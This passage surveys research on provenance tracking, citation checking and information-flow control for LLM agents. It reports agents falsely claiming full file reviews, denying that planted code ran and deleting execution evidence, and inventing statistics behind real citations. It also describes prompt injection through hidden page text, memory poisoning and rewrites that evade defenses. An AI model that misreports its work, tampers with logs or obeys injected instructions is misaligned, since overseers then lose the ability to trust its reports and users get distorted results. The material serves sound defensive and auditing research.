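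Agents' own statements about their work are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, each small enough to fit in the model's context, and compared the final reports with the record of tool calls. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one file. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8 percent falsely claimed full coverage and another 27.5 percent did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

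Even an honest report leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final message referred to about one action in eleven. A summary should be shorter than a log, so this is not a sign of deception. But the further an agent's actions departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled that plan. An auditor who relied on the report could mistake intended steps for completed ones.

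*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows why the record has to be out of the agent's reach. The experiments planted files that could run in place of the software modules an agent meant to use. In one trial, an agent based on GLM-5.3 reported that the planted file had never run, but an independent log recorded 19 executions. In other trials, agents deleted or overwrote the file that marked an execution, leaving evidence only in the separate file-system log.

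PROV-AGENT's wrapper reliably records a model's response, but any explanation inside that response is still the model's own account. One of the example queries looks up the reasoning behind a printing decision. The answer comes from the model's response, so it is evidence of what the model wrote but not of what caused the decision.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, keeps this boundary explicit. Its links record relations between calls, tools, resources and events, but a link does not mean that one item caused another in the sense of changing the model's decision. It also identifies missing evidence, so an auditor can tell an incomplete record from a complete one.

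### Gaps in existing systems

Wang and colleagues found three gaps in the work they reviewed. The first is that few systems use detailed provenance for several purposes, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and repairing damage. Systems that check citations typically ignore tool calls, and systems that block unsafe tool calls often don't check whether claims are supported.

There is also no benchmark that covers the complete chain from evidence through tools, memory and claims to the final answer and any repair. None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalog measures whether provenance helps a system quarantine a bad source or roll back its effects. High accuracy at finding a planted bug, as in AgentTrace's test, therefore doesn't show whether anyone could use the result to repair the run.

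The survey is not exhaustive. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person independently checked their coding. The finding about combined uses is also based partly on a table that lists only each system's main purpose, so some systems may do more than it shows.

The remaining gap is that none of the provenance and monitoring systems the survey compares has a reported way to detect later changes to its records. Whoever operates the agents could edit, shorten or reorder the log. That is a minor problem for developers debugging their own system, but an outside auditor would have to trust the operator. Signed logs could expose such changes, though they would not reveal that a reviewer had wrongly marked the 25 buses as supported.

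## The case for tying each claim to its evidence

A graph of the whole run can show that the southern inventory reached the writer without showing whether it supports what the writer wrote. Another approach starts from the finished statements and links each claim to the evidence that justifies it, so that a reader can check a report claim by claim.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need with the AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI. One of its projects was meant to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. The experiment raised accuracy but used 23 percent more operations and 18 percent more time, yet the system's paper reported improved training efficiency. The logs recorded the code that ran and its output, but independent evaluators still needed hours to work out how the result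 had led to the efficiency claim.

Rasheed and colleagues consider an agent's work auditable only if an outsider can check it with far less effort than it took to produce, using just the output, the provenance graph and the cited sources. A system fails this test if the reviewer has to rerun experiments or piece together the reasoning from logs.

### A graph of sources, reasoning and claims

The graph that Rasheed and colleagues propose has three kinds of node:

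- A source node holds an excerpt, its address and a timestamp. No arrow leads into it.
- A reasoning node holds one inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it.
- A claim node holds a statement and its position in the report. No arrow leads out of it.

Labels on the arrows show whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. A "supports" arrow also has a strength between 0 and 1 for how fully the first item entails the second, that is, how far accepting the first commits someone to accepting the second.

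A claim's provenance path is everything with arrows leading to that claim. The path for "The city has 65 electric buses" contains the two inventories and the step that adds 40 and 25. It excludes page D, which is about the color of the buses, even if the analyst had that page in its context.

Provenance coverage is the fraction of claims with a complete path. Provenance soundness is about whether the cited sources entail the claims. It takes every pair of a claim *c* and a source *s* that the claim cites, and counts the pairs whose strength *v* is above a threshold τ:

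soundness = (pairs with *v*(*c*, *s*) > τ) / (all pairs)

If the writer cites the southern inventory but says the 25 buses it lists as on order are in service, the claim raises coverage because it has a path to a real document, but it lowers soundness.

The formula penalizes correct claims that need several sources together. Neither inventory alone entails a total of 65, so a claim that correctly cites both contributes two failed pairs. In the notation of Green and colleagues, the claim depends on A·B, but the formula checks A and B separately. A better test would give the judge all the cited sources at once.

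Rasheed and colleagues add two more measures. Contradiction transparency is the share of real conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports. An example of a conflict is a press release figure of 65 when the corrected inventories add up to 63. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

Their worked example has four sources and three claims about whether giving a model retrieved documents makes its answers more accurate. A system that hides its reasoning gets a coverage of 0.33 and a soundness of 0.25, while one with an explicit graph gets 1.0 for both. The example illustrates the measures but does not test them on a working system. The measures are also easy to confuse. A caption explains the 0.25 as one valid citation pair out of four, which fits the definition of soundness, but the main text explains it as the share of claims with a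 complete path, which is coverage.

### From raw data to claims in VeriGraph

In the graph by Rasheed and colleagues, one claim cannot support another. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a working data-analysis agent built around a graph in which claims can support other claims. The graph's nodes are either data, including the variables in the agent's code, or claims in ordinary language, and three types of edge connect them.

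| Edge | Connects | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Data to data | The runtime traces the agent's code | The figures 40 and 25 lead to a variable with the value 65 |
| Grounding | Data to claim | The agent calls a command named "bind" | That variable leads to "The city has 65 electric buses" |
| Derivational | Claim to claim | The agent calls a command named "infer" | That claim and "The city has 13 routes" lead to "There are enough electric buses for every route to have one" |

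The runtime compares the variables before and after each piece of code runs and analyzes the code to determine which variables were used to produce which others. The "bind" command accepts only a variable that already exists. The "infer" command accepts only claims already in the graph and requires a written justification. When the agent finishes, it names the claims that make up its answer, and the software follows the graph's edges back from those claims and keeps only what led to them. Because each command can refer only to earlier items, two claims can never support each other in a circle, which Delete and Rederive has to guard against in databases.

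Jin and colleagues acknowledge that "bind" enforces provenance and not truth. An agent could attach the value 65 to the sentence "The city has 65 electric buses in service" even if 25 of them are on order. An auditor can at least trace that mistake to a single edge. Fabricated data is harder to spot, because if the extractor types the number 25 straight into its code, the total still has a path back to the northern inventory, and a test that checks only for a path to raw data would accept it.

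Jin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to use these commands. They first trained it on about 36,000 examples, then rewarded it for code that ran, inferences that a separate model judged valid, and good final answers. It scored 73.7 overall on four benchmarks, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 with an ordinary code tool (73.2).

Jin and colleagues also measured a Grounding Rate, the share of an answer's claims that a judge could recover from the evidence each system left behind. VeriGraph reached 87.6 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.4, the best of the ordinary agents. When they rewarded only the final answer, VeriGraph's rate fell to 76.5 percent and its overall score fell to 65.4, so the model seems to need direct training in keeping evidence.

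Good grounding does not guarantee a good answer. A version of VeriGraph that was never trained on complete example runs had a Grounding Rate of 95.0 percent but an overall score of only 37.8. On research reports, the full system scored 3.31 for content, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a code tool scored 4.55. Jin and colleagues attribute VeriGraph's low marks on reports to judges' preference for free prose, but that would not explain why another tool-using agent did so much better.

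### Admitting only recorded values

The astrophysics pipeline by Zhou has a stricter rule for numbers. An analysis agent can end its task only by submitting a report, and a validator checks each number in it. A number passes if it meets one of three conditions:

- It appears in the recorded output of an approved analysis tool, and the report cites that output.
- It appears in the research request.
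- The report gives its location in a cited paper.

Numbers from shell commands, web pages or files the agent read do not qualify, and neither does anything computed from synthetic data. If a number fails, the agent gets the report back with the reasons.

In one of the runs with weaker models, an agent had computed the two missing quantities in a shell session because no approved tool could fit the required model. The lead agent left them out because the calculation had not subtracted the background signal, and the validator's rule would have excluded them too.

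This arrangement depends on the approved tools, some of which the agents write themselves. Every new tool must pass automatic checks and a review by a model from a different provider. When Zhou planted 65 defects in the toolkit, the automatic checks stopped 18 and the reviewing model stopped 46 of the other 47. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect, though most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or the code.

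The rule establishes where a number came from but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. In its main test, the pipeline reproduced 14 published measurements of X-rays from the black hole system Cygnus X-1, all within three standard errors. But all ten quantities describing the degree of polarization were lower than the published ones, even though each had valid provenance. A companion study traced the difference to the way the analysis weighted individual events.

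The validator also checks only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, not that it comes from the right place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most altered numbers matched something in an agent's files by chance. Such matches are less likely in a single tool output, but still possible. The validator doesn't compare numbers from papers with the papers themselves, because text extracted from PDF files is unreliable. An invented number with a plausible page reference would therefore pass.

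### Finding the passage behind a finished answer

VeriGraph and Zhou's pipeline both require control over the agent's tools, whereas BLIP, by Lin and colleagues, needs only the text, the question and access to the model that gave the answer. One intended use is a database of police use-of-force records, for which journalists need officers' names from more than 3,500 cases with over 1.5 million pages. Given a 35-page document, GPT-4o mini names "Officer Anderson, Maya" (name changed). To confirm the name, a journalist might have to read all 35 pages. BLIP looks for a short passage that leads the same model to the same name.

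1. **Prune.** BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. It gives the model the best block, then the best two, and so on, always in their original order, until the model returns an equivalent answer. If this takes more than about eight blocks, BLIP switches to a binary search for the number it needs.
2. **Refine.** Starting from the end of the remaining text, BLIP removes one sentence and asks again. If the answer stays the same, it tries removing the next two sentences, then the next four. If the answer changes, it restores what it has just removed and goes back to single sentences. It repeats the process until nothing more can go.

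The resulting passages are minimal, meaning that removing any single sentence would change the answer. In tests on five document collections, they averaged between 3 and 11 percent of the text, and finding them cost about as much as asking the original question.

BLIP returns a passage only after checking that it reproduces the answer, so Lin and colleagues ran a more demanding test, with 200 questions about tables for which they knew the correct source rows. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96 to 100 percent of the questions, depending on the set. Models that had to name their own sources gave exactly the right rows for 58 to 83 percent.

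A passage can reproduce an answer without supporting it. For example, a model asked when a paper was published may take the right year from the reference-list entry for a different paper. Rerunning the model can't distinguish this passage from a good one, so BLIP can return several passages for a person to choose from. No passage can justify a wrong answer, though reading what BLIP returns may reveal the mistake. BLIP could also return no passage for an invented answer. If the extractor would output "25 buses" without any document, the refinement step can remove every sentence, so an empty result is a sign that the answer may be invented.

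### How often citations hold up

Most research agents don't use any of these methods. They write a report and add links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this task with questions from two research benchmarks. Their software extracted each cited sentence, fetched the linked page and checked whether the link worked. It then used a language model to judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

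For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic. The pages supported the facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. The three open models scored 24 to 51 percent, and they produced valid citations for at most 40 percent of the questions. A reader who only checks that a link leads to a relevant page will therefore miss most of the errors.

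Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls that two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92 percent throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models could still find suitable pages but had more trouble keeping facts from many pages separate.

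The test itself may cause some of the failures. It counts a fact as unsupported if the judge is uncertain. It also cuts each page to 5,000 characters, at least for the relevance check, and if the fact check uses the same shortened text, anything further down the page counts as missing. When a citation ends a passage, the software assigns it to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it belongs to them. The software also judges each source separately, so the claim of 65 buses would fail twice if it cited both inventories. Longer searches probably produce reports that combine more sources, so judging sources separately could account for part of the decline.

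The sample also appears smaller than the 130 questions the study lists, since all 14 success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model. The developers of the commercial models have since released newer ones. Still, a drop from 79 to 17 percent is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the scoring, and all the commercial models showed the gap between relevant pages and supported facts.

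### Which agent broke the link

In a pipeline, a citation has to survive several handoffs. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find out where it gets lost. They compare each sentence an agent writes with that agent's own inputs, on the assumption that the inputs are correct. A language model extracts the passages that support the sentence and checks their citations. The test can find four types of mistake:

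- **Hallucination:** the inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of text that has no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the agent had cited evidence but wrote the sentence without a citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

If the extractor invents "25 buses" and the analyst copies it along with its citation, only the extractor has made a mistake. The test also checks each claim against its supporting passages together, so it can accept a total that can only be derived from both inventories.

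To explain an error in a final report, the software first tests the agent that wrote the report. If that agent passes, the software tests the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues in this way until it finds a mistake or reaches an original document.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. In each system, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

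| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports are attributed to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the search for an error's source runs backward from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator and the invention isn't counted. The 84.7 percent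 is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and someone looking for fabricated data would have to continue the search past that point.

In the final reports, 58.7 percent of AI-Q's claims had adequate citations, compared with 28.5 percent of MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent of TrajectoryKit's. Hallucinations made up about 31 percent of the errors for AI-Q, 11 percent for MS-Agent and 95 percent for TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model for every role. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that did not contain it. Developers can restore a lost citation by looking through the earlier notes, but they have to remove an invented statistic from the report.

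Human annotators labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the automatic test agreed with their final labels on 76 percent of them. That is good enough to compare agents, but the test could easily be wrong about any single sentence.

The most reliable passages in AI-Q were excerpts from single documents, and only 3.8 percent of these excerpts had a problem. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the researchers' notes. Separately, they told it not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, either change raised the share of adequately cited claims from 64.5 to about 70 percent without lowering report quality. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the gain is promising but uncertain.

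### Citations added after the fact

A citation can support a statement without showing what the model used to write it. For example, a model can write a sentence from memory, then search for a page that agrees with it and cite that page. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation corroborative if its source supports the statement and contributive if its source influenced the model.

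The difference matters for containing poisoned inputs. Suppose a wiki page contains a hidden sentence telling AI readers to leave out the southern depot. The writer obeys and reports only that the northern depot has 40 electric buses, citing the northern inventory. The citation is accurate and the claim is true, but no link connects the claim to the page that distorted the report.

Corroboration is enough to decide whether to believe a claim, but when a source turns out to be unreliable, deciding which claims to recheck requires a record of which sources the model used for each claim.

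BLIP partly ties an answer to its evidence by rerunning the model. This shows that a passage is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model relied on it the first time. VeriGraph and Zhou's pipeline record computations as they happen, so nobody has to guess how a total was calculated, though an agent still writes the description of that total.

GenerationPrograms makes the use of sources part of writing the answer. A model reads the question and the documents, then writes a short program for each sentence of the answer. The program can paraphrase a source sentence, compress it, fuse it with others or extract it unchanged. For example, it might fuse sentence 4 of the northern inventory with sentence 17 of the southern one, with an instruction to compare the depots. Other model calls carry out these operations, and the software cites every source sentence used.

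Wan and colleagues compared this with asking the same model, GPT-4o, to write an answer and its citations together. They scored citations with F1, which combines how often the cited documents fully support a statement with how often the citations are relevant to it. The score rose from 62.7 to 87.1 on one set of questions and from 55.4 to 94.4 on another. Every sentence had a citation, whereas the ordinary method left 26 and 40 percent of sentences uncited. The answers matched the reference answers somewhat less well, with scores falling from 44.0 to 41.0 and from 39.4 to 32.3, though human evaluators saw a smaller decline.

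The operations can introduce errors of their own. On the first set of questions, the input sentences entailed the output in only 85.8 percent of operations. Because each operation has few inputs, the software can check it separately and try up to five alternatives if the check fails, which raised the figure to 87.7 percent. Wan and colleagues also exclude tasks that need complex reasoning. The four operations can present the two inventories together, but none is meant for adding 40 and 25.

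The method can also produce citations for existing text by writing a program that reconstructs it. On answers for which people had marked the relevant source sentences, this reached an F1 score of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for asking a model directly. But such a program shows only how a sentence could have been derived from the sources, which may differ from how it was actually produced.

Even when the program comes first, it records only the sentences the model selected. The model that writes the program has read every document, including the poisoned page. If the hidden instruction makes the model skip the southern depot, every sentence in the answer can have an accurate source list, and none of those lists will include the poisoned page.

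## The case for trust labels that the model cannot change

The poisoned page is missing from every source list, but the runtime put that page into the model's context and can mark whatever the model writes afterwards. Information-flow control, which computer security researchers developed in the 1970s, does this with trust labels. A trust label shows how far to trust a data item's origin, and it passes to anything derived from that item.

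Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method in three steps. Tools label the data they bring in. The runtime copies the labels to everything the data may have influenced. Before each tool call, a policy engine uses the labels to allow the call, block it or ask a person. Because ordinary code does this work, a hidden instruction that fools the model can't change a label. The method assumes that someone will eventually fool the model and limits what the model can do then.

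### The join rule

The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). If an item has several inputs, its label is their join, written ⊔, which is the least trusted of the input labels:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

Suppose the two bus inventories are trusted and a public wiki page is not. A total that the analyst computes from the inventories alone is trusted. If the wiki page was also in the analyst's context, the total is untrusted, even if the analyst ignored the page. In the algebra of Green and colleagues, alternative sources could restore trust because its sum operation takes the higher of two trust levels. The join has no such operation, so the total would remain untrusted even if a trusted press release also gave it.

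*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, an output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. The drawback is over-tainting, where distrust labels spread to so many items that they block useful work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines over-tainting for different arrangements of agents.

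Labels can also be sets of people. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written an item, and the join of two such labels is their union. A confidentiality label lists everyone who may read the item, and the join is the intersection. In Microsoft's example, Alex has one email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't entitled to see them. An agent that has read both emails drafts a reply to Marco. The people allowed to read the draft are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

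### How FIDES plans around untrusted text

Under the join rule, an agent that reads one public web page loses access to every tool that requires a trusted context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that avoids much of this loss. Its planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, can work with untrusted text without seeing it.

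Suppose a user asks for a summary of the wiki page about the southern depot and wants it sent to the city's planning office.

1. The planner calls a tool that fetches the page. The text is untrusted and the conversation so far is trusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second, quarantined model to summarize the variable. This model has no tools. FIDES puts its summary into another variable, which is also untrusted.
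3. The planner calls the email tool, with the planning office as the recipient and the second variable as the message. It has seen only trusted text, so the policy allows the call. FIDES inserts the summary as the call runs.

An instruction hidden in the page can't change the recipient or start another tool, but it can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but it would then block every summary of an untrusted page.

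Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the page. The user might want an inspection booked if the page mentions a new delivery, for example. The planner can restrict the quarantined model to a yes or no answer and then read that answer. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, and a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. Whoever edited the page could still cause a needless inspection. If the planner needs more than a yes or no, it can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

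Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environments. They paired each task with attacks that place instructions in the data the agent reads. The "basic" planner in the table reads everything directly. The completion rates are averages over the four environments for tasks without an attack. All results are for GPT-4o.

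| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0% |

The checks stop the attacks, and hiding the text allows some tasks to be completed that the checks would otherwise block. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 60.8 percent of tasks with the checks on, compared with 44.4 percent for the basic planner. The tested version didn't include the restricted yes-or-no answers.

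The zeros depend on two choices. First, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack arrived with the right label. In practice, somebody has to decide in advance which sources to distrust. Second, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, which they excluded after inspection. They do not count an outcome as an attack if it only changes text, such as making a travel assistant praise a particular place. That definition is reasonable for an assistant that sends emails and moves money, but in a pipeline that writes reports, altered text is the harm.

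*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies. Its agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted item, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

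In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES treats a tool as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. The post advises developers to skip FIDES if the worst an agent can produce is a wrong answer rather than a wrong action.

### MemLineage and distrust that lasts between sessions

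FIDES keeps its labels only during a run. An agent with a long-term memory could summarize a poisoned page today, save the summary and act on it next week, when the page is no longer in its context. This is provenance laundering, in which a model rewrites untrusted content so that it appears to come from a trusted source. A digital signature on the summary wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent did write it.

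Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, attach the labels to the memory itself. When an agent saves an entry, their system, MemLineage, does four things:

1. **Parents.** It lists the earlier entries that were in the agent's context and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry.
2. **Label.** It computes the new entry's trust label from the parents' labels and weights.
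3. **Signature.** It signs the text, label, parents and weights with the writer's private key, so that any later change to them invalidates the signature.
4. **Log.** It adds a fingerprint of the entry to an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a notice of the deletion and leaves the original record in the log, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give everything in the context a weight of 1. Another method uses a second language model to estimate each parent's influence. A third measures the model's internal attention to each parent, which requires access to the model's parameters.

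The labels run from 0 for trusted through 1 (derived from trusted entries) and 2 (derived from untrusted entries) to 3 for external content such as web pages. An entry *c* takes the highest, meaning least trusted, label among the parents *p* whose weight *w* exceeds a threshold τ:

label(*c*) = max { label(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

For example, let τ be 0.3, and suppose the agent writes a note about the southern depot from the inventory (label 0, weight 0.9) and the wiki page (label 3). The note gets label 3 if the wiki page's weight is 0.6, but label 0 if it is 0.2, because 0.2 is below τ. MemLineage also assigns label 0 when no parent's weight exceeds τ.

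A gate then checks every sensitive action, such as a payment or an outgoing email. It looks up the labels of the memory entries behind the action and can allow it, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted entries and let the agent try again. It can also replace a single detail. For example, if a payment's recipient came from an untrusted note and a trusted bill names the proper recipient, the gate uses the name on the bill. Ouyang and Hou tried this on 13 actions whose contexts mixed trusted and untrusted material. A gate that checked each context as a whole refused all 13, while the one that checked each detail separately completed 9 and kept the attacker's values out of every action. The agent can still use untrusted memories to answer harmless questions.

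### A threshold that fails on longer chains

Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust reaches the end of a chain if every link is stronger than a threshold τ. The guarantee therefore depends on the weights, and one weak link is enough to lose the label.

To illustrate this, they assume a judge model that becomes less sure of the connection each time the agent rewrites its own summary. The weight of the *K*th link is

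*w* = 0.9 · 0.7^(*K*−1).

The first link has a weight of 0.9, and each later link has 70 percent of the weight before it.

| Number of links | Weight of the last link | Label at the end, τ = 0.3 | Label at the end, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 2 | 0.63 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 3 | 0.44 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | 0.22 | Trusted | Untrusted |

A developer who tests only one rewriting step would find that a threshold of 0.3 works by a wide margin. After five steps, though, the last link falls below the threshold and the text from the wiki page becomes trusted. The threshold would have to be below about 0.22 to prevent this. A higher threshold is less strict, because it lets more untrusted text become trusted.

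The schedule of weights is an assumption, and Ouyang and Hou didn't measure how quickly a real judge's confidence falls. Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids the decay but brings back the over-tainting that the weights are meant to reduce.

### How MemLineage performed against attacks

The main test used three scripted attacks on an agent's memory. Each ended with the agent attempting a sensitive action.

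| How the false entry reached the memory | No defense | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer added it | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| It arrived by an accepted route, under the agent's name | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
| The agent wrote it while summarizing untrusted text | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |

MemLineage's attack success rate of zero means that it blocked these three scripts. The test harness was deterministic, with no real language model and an attacker who behaved the same way every time. MemLineage also gave every parent a weight of 1, so the decay problem could not arise in the test.

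In a smaller test with real models, one session summarized an untrusted document into memory, and a later session retrieved only the summary. Without a defense, GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16 percent. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo on an agent they had deliberately made easy to manipulate. All six attacks succeeded without a defense, and none did with MemLineage. When the gate could only refuse actions, the agent completed two of the six legitimate tasks. When the gate could also replace untrusted details, the agent completed four, but the replacements came from the benchmark's correct answers, which stood in for the trusted bills.

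No test included an attacker who could adapt to the defense, but Ouyang and Hou constructed three cases by hand to find the design's limits. In one, the agent saved an entry without recording its untrusted parent. In another, the untrusted parent's weight was 0.2, with τ at 0.3. The third was the five-link chain. MemLineage's default settings allowed the sensitive action in all three.

Stricter settings blocked all three cases. One of them blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents, which also stops the agent from acting on a reminder the user saved directly. Ouyang and Hou leave a full test against an adaptive attacker to future work.

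### SafeFlow and messages among several agents

An agent in a pipeline may pass on dangerous material without doing anything suspicious itself. For example, one agent might read a confidential file, another rewrite it and a third prepare an email to an outsider, and each step could be part of a legitimate job. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by copying labels along every link between agents, including delegated tasks, messages, rewrites and summaries.

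SafeFlow has seven labels: two for sensitive sources, four for risky actions such as sending data outside or deleting it, and one for attempts to override the system's instructions. When an agent prepares an irreversible action, SafeFlow holds it until it can inspect the whole workflow. It then looks for forbidden paths, such as one from a confidential file to an outside address. It releases the action only if the task requires it, the target is authorized and no forbidden path leads to it.

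Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in 69.3 percent of them without a defense, 27.5 percent with the best of three other defenses, and 12.7 percent with SafeFlow. SafeFlow lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks from about 95 to about 91 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors SafeFlow because the other defenses, by design, examined only prompts and pending actions, not the messages between agents. An experiment with SafeFlow alone gives better evidence that the labels matter. When only three of the seven labels could pass between agents, the attack success rate rose from 12.7 to 22.8 percent.

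Dai and colleagues also tested SafeFlow on requests they had rewritten to evade it by hiding the evidence of risk, spreading it over more agents, or disguising the tools and targets. These succeeded in 20.9 to 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 84 to 88 percent without a defense. Known techniques for getting around a model's safety training succeeded against SafeFlow in up to 32.3 percent of cases.

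Unlike FIDES, SafeFlow uses a language model to help assign labels and work out what each agent was doing. Only the label copying and the final rules are deterministic. The model can't remove a label, but if it misses the risk in the original request, later steps may have no label to copy. A missing link between two agents has a similar effect, because reading a file and sending an email then look unrelated.

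### Trusted does not mean true

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an integrity label as a record of which sources influenced a piece of data. Together with a policy, the label determines what an agent may do with the data. Neither the label nor the policy establishes whether the data is correct.

| Claim in the bus pipeline | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The southern depot has 250 buses, from the poisoned wiki page | Untrusted | False |
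| The southern depot has 25 buses, from an honest version of the page | Untrusted | True |
| The northern depot has 40 buses, from an inventory later corrected to 38 | Trusted | Out of date |
| The southern depot has 25 buses, invented by an extractor that had read only trusted files | Trusted | Unsupported |

The labels work well against the poisoned page, the kind of fault they were designed for. They don't help with the stale inventory, because its origin hasn't changed. The invented figure is harder still, because the agent that wrote it is part of the system the labels treat as trustworthy. Costa and colleagues assume a trusted planner and note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted.

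In MemLineage, an invented figure with no recorded parents gets label 0, the most trusted level, a valid signature and a permanent log entry. The stricter setting for entries without parents would keep the figure out of sensitive actions. But if the extractor had just read the northern inventory, and every item in the context counts as a parent, the figure gains a trusted parent and passes even the stricter check.

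Storing the figure can make it look more reliable. GitHub's server, in the version Microsoft helped to extend, labels files from private repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. If the extractor saves its table in the city's private repository, the analyst will receive the invented figure as trusted data.

Trusted inputs don't guarantee a sound decision either. In one AgentDojo task, the agent was supposed to change a user's password if it found a suspicious bank transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, and the agent never looked at them. It decided from the amounts that one payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

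Developers could instead label all model output as untrusted, but in a pipeline where every step is a model, every result would then carry the same label. The labels that list possible writers are a more useful compromise. If the runtime added each agent to the list, the total of 65 would carry the label {northern depot, southern depot, extractor, analyst}. The label wouldn't expose the fabrication, but once someone had found it, a search for "extractor" would return everything else the agent might have affected.

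An agent's level of trust can also change with its record. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, separate system with almost the same name that assigns trust levels to agents as well as data. An agent that misuses information, for instance by hallucinating sensitive output, drops to a lower level and can regain trust through a long run of good behavior. But the extractor would lose trust this way only if something other than its label revealed that the 25 buses were invented.

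## The case for checking the content instead of its origin

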